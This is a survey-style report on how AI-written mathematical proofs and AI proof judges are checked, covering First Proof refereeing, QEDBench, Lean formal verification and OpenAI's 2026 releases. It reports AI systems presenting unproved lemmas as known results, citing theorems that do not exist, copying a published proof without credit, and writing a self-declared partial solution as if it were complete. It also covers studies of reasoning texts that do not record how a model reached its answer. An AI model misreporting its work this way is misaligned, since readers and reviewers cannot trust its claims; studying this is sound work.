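The comparison with people is imperfect because people graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones, on which the models did worse. People were also stricter. They rejected 17% of correct solutions, while no model rejected more than 9.5%. One way to allow for strictness is to subtract the share of correct solutions rejected from the share of flawed ones rejected. This gives about 58 percentage points for people, 42 to 48 for GPT-5 and at least 74 for Fable 5. By this measure, the best model was better than people at telling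 sound arguments from unsound ones, even on a harder set of problems.

Most models caught circular arguments, many missed shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. People were also close to chance on missing steps. Some of these failures may be due to leniency, since a teacher might give full marks to a pupil who skips an easy step. The instructions warned about logical gaps but gave no worked example with a missing step. They did include a shuffled solution that deserved a score of 1, so failures on shuffled steps are harder to excuse.

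Sun and colleagues think the correct answer biases the models. In one problem, Jeff has 60 cars and trucks, with twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution justifies the answer of 20 trucks with a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the internal activity of four models with public weights. While a model read a flawed solution that it had previously passed, they replaced the activity produced by the correct answer with the activity produced by that answer plus one. The argument stayed the same, but the verdict changed in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. It is reasonable to reject a solution with a wrong answer, but the change shows that the models had often passed the flawed argument because its answer was right. Sun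 and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards correct final answers, but they did not test this.

### Unsound reasoning or an imperfect record

Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Models may often reach correct answers by unsound reasoning, or their computation may be sound and the written text a poor record of it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported on the dispute in July 2026.

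Several experiments suggest that a model's answer can depend only loosely on its reasoning text. In 2024, William Merrill and others at New York University found that strings of dots could work as well as readable reasoning text. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Another 2025 study, by Weiyan Shi and others, found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps of some open models had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

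Kambhampati hypothesizes that models mostly retrieve and combine patterns from their training data, and that the reasoning text helps the way mumbling might jog a person's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects some of the critical research. He said well-known failures reported by Apple researchers came from a training quirk and no longer affect models from GPT-5.5 onwards. He also pointed to an OpenAI model's proof about the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, and said the model reasons as a human would. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning text, so outsiders cannot check his claim about its reasoning against the original.

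The experiments with dots and irrelevant text show that a model can do useful computation that does not appear in its text, but not that this computation is sound. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studied models that settle on an answer before writing their reasons, and found this mostly when the answer was correct. A model might have the answer first and write the explanation afterwards, as a person would if asked to explain why 7 × 8 is 56. The study did not cover reasoning models.

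Models differ widely in how well their written reasoning records how they reached an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models hints that could influence their answers, and the share of faithful reasoning texts ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These figures may be somewhat too low, because a text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, including texts that left out important parts of the model's decision.

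When a model answers "no" to two opposite questions or gives full marks to a circular argument, as described above, its computation has failed, however well or badly the text records it. A bad method can also produce correct answers. Quanta Magazine cites research by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models did well on visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts.

Correct answers with faulty explanations are harder to classify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have guessed from small cases that n = 1 was the only solution, or it may have had a better reason that it did not write down. Readers cannot tell which from the transcript alone. It is more informative to change the problem so that a shortcut would fail, as the impossible mechanics problems did. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on them is evidence that it checked whether the stated facts were consistent instead of blindly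 applying a familiar method.

How much this matters depends on what people want from the model. Mitchell gives the example of AlphaFold, a Google system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can use its predictions without understanding how it reached them, because they can test the results. In a mathematical proof, the written argument is the result, so a missing step is a defect regardless of what the model computed internally.

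## Blind refereeing of AI proofs by mathematicians

Before a journal publishes a mathematics paper, its editor asks referees from the same field to work through the argument and look for missing steps. A project called First Proof does the same with proofs written by AI. Its organisers, who include Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University and Lauren Williams of Harvard, released three batches of ten research problems in 2026, tightening the rules each time.

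### Three batches, three designs

The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal trial. The problems came from the organisers' own research, and the organisers had solved them but not published the proofs. Anyone could try an AI system on the problems for a week, and then the organisers released their solutions. They set no rules and graded nothing, so participants argued about the results in an online forum. In the Nature news report *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) adds that nobody could independently check whether people had helped the systems.

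*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second batch, in June, for which the organisers ran the tests themselves. Mathematicians contributed ten new problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. An expert refereed each human proof first. In short preliminary tests, models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the ten problems. The organisers dropped two other candidate problems because their solutions followed quickly from published results.

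Each system then had one attempt at every problem, with 24 hours for the whole set and no human help. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three entrants were harnesses, which are programs that call one or more models many times and check the results: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, Moonshot from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton.

About 30 experts met at Harvard to grade the solutions. The editors had replaced the systems' names with random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. The referees knew that they were reading AI-written proofs, so the blinding guarded against favouring a company or team but not against a general prejudice for or against AI. Two or three referees read each solution and chose one of four verdicts:

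- **Essentially flawless:** only matters of style remain.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors, which are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but repairing the proof would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** it is unclear whether anyone could rescue the strategy.

The first two verdicts counted as a pass, so the boundary between minor and major revisions mattered most. When referees asked how to tell them apart, the editors told them to imagine that a mathematician in the field had repaired the error. If the referee would trust the repair without reviewing it, the revision was minor.

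ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the wrong paper for a smooth construction; the construction in that paper is less smooth. The referees could name the right paper, so they asked only for minor revisions. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 depended on a claim that it wrongly described as known. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but after spending a lot of time on it, they agreed that proving it would take substantial work. They debated whether to recommend major revisions or rejection, and the editors rejected the solution.

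The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated lower than "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations, so a pass reflects only the mathematics.

| System, second batch | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
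| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and 7 of the 10 problems had at least one passing solution. Technical faults corrupted some of Momus's runs, so its result may understate its ability.

Sources disagree slightly about ProofCouncil's score. Castelvecchi gives it six out of ten, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* says the best system got "six or seven" basically right. First Proof's later announcement implies seven. The difference is Problem 6, which ProofCouncil did not answer because of errors in OpenAI's service. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed this problem and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other one.

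The third batch followed in October 2026, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that referees now scored correctness, exposition (how clearly the proof is written) and attribution (whether it credits earlier work) separately. Wrong answers could receive negative scores, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scale ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution counted as correct if its correctness scores averaged at least 0.5.

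| System, third batch | Main models used | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no harness | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 withheld |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Siege was the only system that often declined to submit an answer. Three of its five submissions were correct, compared with seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten, so in this small sample declining did not make its submissions more reliable than Astra's.

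Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. First Proof (2026) reported that every solution from its harness contained major errors. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

The solutions were weaker in writing and citation than in correctness. Referees found the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition, even though it ranked first on correctness.

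First Proof has scheduled the fourth batch for the first half of January 2027. It will test open-weight systems separately to find out how they fail.

### What the referees found

The referees' reports on the second batch describe errors that are not apparent from the scores out of ten. Referees repeatedly complained that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest ones. One solution to Problem 9 justified the equation (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 8 was mostly clear, but it covered easy material at length and gave the crucial step one vague paragraph. It said that the step followed from standard arguments, which the referees considered insufficient, and it cited important works that were irrelevant to the claim.

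Problem 3 shows how a proof of this kind can look complete. It can be described as a game in which a pot of $1 is split among several coins, each of which lands heads with probability p. A player wins the share of every coin that lands heads, which comes to p dollars on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which the chance of winning at least p dollars is at least p, however the pot is split.

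Some values are easy to rule out. Suppose p is 0.4 and three coins have equal shares. The player needs at least 40 cents, which takes at least two heads, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. This is less than 0.4, so 0.4 is ruled out. The same game rules out everything between 1/3 and 1/2, and a game with two equal shares rules out everything between 1/2 and 1.

The difficult part is the range up to 1/3, where mathematicians suspect the statement holds but have not fully proved it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a claimed proof for the whole range, which relied on two lemmas (intermediate results). One reduced games with unequal shares to games with equal shares, and the other gave a bound for the equal-share case. The rest of the argument was straightforward and appeared correct.

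But ChatGPT did not prove either lemma. It cited papers for them, and the referees found that the papers did not contain them. Even a slightly weaker version of the first lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is unsolved. ChatGPT had in effect reduced the question to a second one that is probably at least as hard, and then described the second as solved.

UCLA's harness submitted much the same argument, and the referees found a counterexample to its version of the first lemma. Both systems used GPT-5.5 Pro, so their agreement was little evidence that the argument was correct.

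ProofCouncil passed with a narrower claim. It proved the statement only for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k, where k is at least 6. The referees considered the second family new. They asked for minor revisions, partly because the solution had missed a connection to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns how many small groups of numbers have a non-negative sum when the whole list does. The human authors had used that connection to prove the statement for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. A pass on this problem therefore did not require a complete answer, and the human authors did not have one either.

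Problem 4 came from Larry Guth of MIT, and no system made substantial progress towards solving it. In a more blatant false citation, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers, and deduced the answer in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, but a reader who didn't check the reference would see a short and valid deduction.

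An error in the solution to Problem 5 was much harder to spot. The problem is whether a randomly disturbed heat equation can have more than one long-run statistical pattern. ChatGPT's proof needed a certain property to hold from every starting point, but it cited a result that guarantees the property only from almost every starting point, so exceptions are possible. ChatGPT described this as the key point in its solution. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the mistake.

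The systems also borrowed proofs without credit. Problem 2 is a variant of a question about Möbius bands, which are strips joined at the ends after a half twist. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had proved that a paper band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, and for First Proof he posed a version with triangles that can stretch and shrink. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same labels T, B, D and H, but never cited it. UCLA's harness cited two older papers on the subject but not his. One referee, evidently Schwartz, wrote that it was "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited.

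A journal might have rejected such a paper for plagiarism, but all three solutions passed because the mathematics was right. The missing citations also make these proofs harder to check, since the quickest check is to compare each proof with the original.

Some successful solutions were not adaptations. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 was new and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. The three correct solutions to Problem 9 differed from the human solution and from one another.

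The solutions also varied in how openly they reported their gaps. ProofCouncil stated that it had not proved the main result in Problem 4. Princeton's harness began its answer to Problem 9 by calling it a partial solution, but wrote much of the rest as though it were complete. Software could find this internal contradiction without understanding the mathematics. In most of the other cases, an expert had to know the field or read the cited paper to find the flaw.

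### Why the detail is in the wrong place

A study of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook, offers a partial explanation for the excess of routine detail. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions in the *Elements*. Each proof could use Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and any earlier proposition. The researchers compared the results cited in each proof with those cited in Heath's standard English translation.

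The overlap between two proofs is the number of results that both cite divided by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The average overlap was about 0.68 between two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and about 0.37 between Opus's proofs and the human proofs.

The models' proofs relied more on definitions and basic assumptions than the human proofs did. These made up about 40% of the citations in Opus's proofs, compared with 13% in the human ones. Human authors tend to cite a later proposition that already sums up several steps, whereas the models often cited the material it was derived from. Instructing GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

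Some of this gap may arise because the models had to list everything they used, while Heath leaves many definitions and assumptions unmentioned. But the models also reached further back than the human proofs when the researchers counted only citations of propositions. It is uncertain whether the same habit explains the misplaced detail in research proofs, since Euclid's system is small and the models could see the whole list of permitted results.

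### Whether model judges reach the same verdicts

Expert refereeing is slow. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Abouzaid said a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Many researchers therefore use AI judges, which can grade thousands of proofs. Several studies have compared their verdicts with experts' verdicts.

The largest such study, *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, February 2026), had five models write proofs for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Seven model judges then graded the same proofs. The proofs contained mistakes that models had made unprompted, unlike the damaged solutions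 in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that figure, at 72.2%, but it disagreed with the experts on about a fifth of the proofs. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that they had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. Out of 100 typical proofs, it would wrongly pass about 13 and wrongly fail about 8, and these errors would largely cancel out in the overall pass rate.

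The Ramanujan Challenge, held in July and August 2026, used harder problems and newer judges. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 137 solutions, all or most written with AI, to eight research-level number theory questions. Human graders found 54 of the written proofs correct, 30 partly correct and 53 seriously flawed. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna then graded the proofs on the same three-point scale.

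The models graded everything twice, once unaided and once with a pipeline that summarised each written proof and its accompanying code separately, listed problems and looked for conflicts between proof and code. The table counts a proof as "flawed" if the experts did not pass it or, in the Ramanujan Challenge, did not grade it as fully correct. The figures marked "about" were calculated from the published rates.

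| Judge | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| QEDBench: GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | about 9% |
| QEDBench: DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| QEDBench: Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | about 2% |
| Ramanujan: three models, unaided | about 12% | 28.4% |
| Ramanujan: three models, with pipeline | about 8% | 35.8% |

The newer judges accepted far fewer flawed proofs but rejected far more sound ones. The two tests differ in difficulty and grading scale, so this does not prove that newer judges are stricter in general. It does show that a judge can make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other without getting better overall. The pipeline also made the judges stricter, while their exact agreement with the human grades fell slightly, from 66.2% to 63.3%. Always giving the most common human grade would have produced 39.4% agreement.

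The pipeline helped more with computer code, which a judge can run. Agreement rose from 54.2% to 63.3%, and wrongly accepted submissions fell by half. Many of the submissions also included formal proofs in the language Lean, some with placeholders for missing steps. Only 11% of the written proofs accompanied by these incomplete Lean files were correct, compared with 49% of those whose Lean files had no placeholders.

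Anyone deciding whether to trust an accepted proof needs to know how often such proofs turn out to be flawed. In QEDBench, experts had failed about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed. In the Ramanujan Challenge, about one in five of the proofs that the unaided judges called correct were flawed, even though these judges accepted a much smaller share of the flawed proofs. The rate was higher because most of the written proofs in the Ramanujan Challenge were flawed, while most of those in QEDBench were sound. A judge's approval is therefore weaker evidence on harder problems, where more of the proofs are wrong.

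The human grades in the Ramanujan Challenge are also weaker evidence than First Proof's. Each part of a submission was graded by one person, who first consulted an AI-written list of possible problems. These lists may have drawn the human grades towards the models' assessments, so independent experts might agree with the judges less. But a single grader also makes mistakes, and these are counted as disagreements with the judge.

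QEDBench gives some clues about why AI judges misgrade proofs. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Several judges were too generous in combinatorics and too harsh in complex analysis, where experts accept routine steps without seeing them written out. Stricter grading rules barely changed the correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts', which went from 0.69 to 0.67.

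It also matters whether a judge wrote the argument it is judging. When Jiang and colleagues let the models in their harness review their own intermediate results, the models rejected 3 of 831, a rate too low to provide much protection. A separate model then reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, or about 10%. The researchers chose some of the 206 deliberately, so this is not a reliable estimate of the overall error rate, and no expert checked which reviewer was right.

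The Euclid study is the most favourable to model judges. A judge flagged 29 errors in three runs of Claude Opus 4.6, and two human experts overturned 3 of them. About 90% of its flags were right, on material that mathematicians have studied for more than two thousand years. That figure is weak evidence about how many errors the judge missed, because the experts read every proof it had flagged but only a sample of those it had classed as valid by a different route, and the judge was told to presume a proof valid unless it found a defect from a fixed list. For the same reasons, the judge's finding that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made no errors is less certain than it looks.

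No proposition went wrong in all three runs, so comparing several attempts at a proof might have exposed most of the 26 confirmed errors. Such a comparison would not have helped with Problem 3, where two systems relied on the same unproved step.

### What ten problems can show

Ten problems are enough to show that AI can do research-level mathematics, because a system that writes an essentially flawless proof of an unpublished result without human help has done so at least once. First Proof publishes the problems, the solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs, which makes such cases unusually easy to verify.

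If the ten problems were a random sample from a much larger collection, GPT-6 Astra's score of 7 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. ProofCouncil's lead over Astra in the third batch is just as uncertain. ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra did not, and Astra solved one that ProofCouncil did not. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance more than 60% of the time. The gap between Astra's 7 and the open-weight system's 0 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it concerns only one open-weight model in one harness.

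Improvement between batches is also hard to measure. OpenAI's entry went from 5 correct solutions to 7, but the problems and the referees had changed. A different set of ten problems could easily have produced the same difference even if the models had not improved, although other evidence leaves little doubt that they did.

The problems are also not a random sample of mathematics. Each has a fairly short proof that a human had already found, and several models had already failed on every problem in the second batch. The time mathematicians spent on a problem was a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Problem 6 took two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort, but two systems solved it essentially flawlessly. The mathematicians who contributed Problem 8 thought an advanced graduate student could solve it, but no system passed. Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems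 tended to be further from anything in the published literature. This fits the results on Problem 2, where a close relative of the answer had already been published.

Problems with no known solution are a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 that were still open in August 2026 and required a formal proof in Lean for each. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other AI systems solved none. AI systems have also solved famous open problems outside such tests, including the Erdős unit distance problem. Those results show what AI can do at its best, but they don't give a success rate because people announce successes and not failures, as the mathematician Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote.

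## Expert checks of AI mathematics after release

First Proof's referees graded whatever the systems submitted, but specialists usually check AI mathematics after a company has announced that its model solved a problem and published the proof. In 2026 many of these published proofs came with a formal version in Lean, which replaces much of a referee's work but leaves some questions that only experts in the field can answer.

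### What a formal proof settles

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, software does the checking because there are too many steps for a person. Mathematicians have formalised the four-colour theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, which Hales proved.

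A program called the kernel makes the final check. It rejects any step that doesn't follow, whether a person or a model wrote the proof and however many mistakes the model made before reaching it. If the check succeeds, the statement in the code is a theorem.

Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal statement is the one people care about. For example, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

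Someone would soon notice that slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author had excluded 0 but required n to be a multiple of 4. Fermat could prove that case in the 17th century, and Lean would accept the proof even in a file named after the full theorem.

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about Lean code, especially if a model wrote it:

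1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem as mathematicians would state it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The last question matters in practice because the kernel has had a bug of the kind that could let a false proof through. Even compiling a proof can be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

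### The statement, the theorem and the claim

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that a formal proof supports an announcement only if the statement encoded in Lean, the theorem in the paper and the advertised achievement all match. Lean's kernel checks only that the encoded statement is proved. Someone who can read both Lean and the mathematics has to compare that statement with the theorem in the paper. Comparing the theorem with the advertised achievement requires knowledge of the literature, to judge what is new, who deserves credit and how much of a famous problem the theorem covers.

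Buzzard found a clear mismatch between a paper that OpenAI released in October 2026 and the Lean code that came with it. The paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The formal check therefore does not cover the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary impressive in itself. He counted about 38 such mismatches among the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, or 13%. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the papers' main results, only that it went with the papers. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, suggested that the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a question in topology, was another case.

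The difficulty of comparing the Lean statement with the paper depends on the subject. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contains definitions that human experts have reviewed, and a statement that uses only those may be a few lines long. Other subjects need new definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

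He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right. If one of them accidentally left a group off the list, the classification would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But this reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that accidentally let extra groups onto the list, because the resulting theorem would be weaker and could still be proved.

People can also dispute the credit for a correct theorem. In 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by predicting infinite speeds. The company said it had certified the proof in Lean, which can check whether a proof is correct but can't settle a dispute over credit. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and his colleague Levent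 Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this.

### The ten results of August 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to the company, an internal model found the arguments, people wrote the 249-page manuscript with the model's help, and the model then formalised the results in Lean. The main formal results for all ten problems contain no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean.

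Sienicki and Sienicki's audit covers 18 assessments of individual chapters, which their review project had collected by 27 August. Further checking has not confirmed any error that these reviewers reported in a main result. Chapter 5 has three assessments, while chapters 4, 6 and 9 have only one each. Some reviewers recalculated constants or worked through lemmas, and others looked mainly at the structure of the proof. For chapter 1, on the density of sphere packings, one reviewer independently recovered the central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.604, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it.

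The audit is not independent. Its authors ran the review project, contributed to the reviews and used generative AI to help write the article, all of which they disclose. One of them belongs to the organisation that supplied the project's assessment form. They also warn against counting the 18 documents as 18 independent reviewers. The absence of confirmed errors is therefore encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the verdicts of First Proof's referees.

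Chapter 8 presents a proof of Ehrhart's conjecture about the maximum volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. (In the plane, the maximum area is 4.5.) One of the chapter's two reviewers asked for minor revisions. The other found several analytic steps too compressed to verify and asked for major revisions, but offered no counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as "verification incomplete", which they distinguish from a confirmed error.

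Since the main result has a formal proof, this disagreement is mostly about the written argument. The theorem encoded in Lean holds even if the manuscript explains it poorly. But a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs the explanation. The formal proof doesn't guarantee that every step in the manuscript is right, because the two may prove the theorem differently.

### An objection to the wrong formula

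In chapter 6, the mistake was the reviewers'. The chapter is about games in which cooperating players can share quantum resources, and about how their chance of winning falls when they must win many games at once. One lemma applies when the players still have a substantial chance of losing the remaining games after winning those in a set D:

average over the remaining games of P(not Wᵢ | W_D) > δ

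Here Wᵢ means winning game i. The manuscript writes "not Wᵢ" as a W with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the chance of losing into the chance of winning. If δ is 0.2 and the players would win each remaining game 90% of the time, the altered condition holds but the real one fails, because they would lose only 10% of the time.

An early audit by Sienicki and Sienicki reported that the lemma had this condition reversed. They write that the objection was plausible for the altered formula and could have supported a counterexample to it. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset manuscript. A formal proof of the main theorem could not have settled the matter by itself, since a paper can contain a false lemma even if its main theorem is true.

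Guo (2026) warns in *Evaluating mathematical merit* that AI tools produce both objections and proofs that are plausible but incorrect. A reported error therefore needs checking just as a proof does, starting with the original document.

### What other mathematicians did with the results

Specialists outside the review project soon began to build on the August results. Their papers are a different kind of evidence from a referee's report, because a mathematician has to understand a construction to reuse it.

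Chapter 3 constructs a group that is not "sofic", meaning roughly that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it. Francesco Fournier-Facio used the same technical criterion to find further examples, and Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom examined the mechanism and built new groups with it. Neither paper is a line-by-line check of chapter 3, but a serious flaw in the mechanism would probably have caused problems in both.

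Chapter 4 refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture, that certain groups can be recovered from an algebra built from them. OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra. The mathematician Zhou, working at the same time with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found one pair of such groups, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The refutation therefore no longer depends on OpenAI's argument, but the infinite family still does.

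Chapter 7 has the strongest corroboration. It concerns the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid in n-dimensional space that is nearest to a given target. OpenAI showed that, under a standard kind of complexity assumption, it is hard even to find a grid point whose distance from the target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest. A later paper by Song raises this factor to almost n^(1/8). In a million dimensions, the two factors are about 1.04 and 5.6. If finding a point within 5.6 times the shortest distance is hard, finding one within 1.04 times is hard too. Song's theorem therefore implies OpenAI's, provided both use the same definitions and assumptions.

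In later work on chapter 8, Liu used several AI systems to work out which shapes reach Ehrhart's limit exactly. Solving this separate problem does not fill in the steps of the chapter's proof that the critical reviewer found too compressed.

The three reviewers of chapter 5, on the difficulty of computing a function called the permanent, were confident in the mathematics but had reservations about credit. The general techniques already existed, and only the constructions that made them work for the permanent were new. A reader of the announcement could easily think the whole method was new.

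### The release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, summarised the release four days later:

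| Measure | Figure on 10 October |
|---|---|
| Problems that OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems covered by the release | 372 |
| Claimed as fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Special cases solved | a further 27% |
| Complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Papers withdrawn | 3 |
| Papers repaired | 14 |

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. None of the three had a Lean version. In his post of 12 November, Buzzard still counted three withdrawn papers.

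Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) were withdrawn, and about 2% have a known fault if the repaired papers are included. These are minimum figures because they include only the faults found so far, and nobody could have refereed 722 research papers in four days. Leech and colleagues remark that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

The sign error also shows how a fault can spread when a model builds on its own unconfirmed results. Several other papers in the release have similar dependencies. One claims that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions (the rational version of Hilbert's tenth problem). Its 62-page proof relies on two new results from the same release, and an error in either would leave the claim unproven.

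Other results are much better established. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. All the zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the middle line, at ½. The paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the result rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Previously, mathematicians could rule them out only in a thin region along the strip's edges that narrows with height.

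This proof has a Lean version, which was replicated in an outside check. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mismatch. The number theorist Frank Calegari called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had expected to see proved without the full hypothesis.

As of 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that many of the papers still had not been checked against all four of his questions, although he had no reason to expect failures. Checking takes time partly because the papers are badly written. theHigherGeometer quoted a blogger who complained that most of them were hard to read even for experts, and who said a colleague had obtained a better version of one by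 asking Claude for it.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Alpöge had no readable paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

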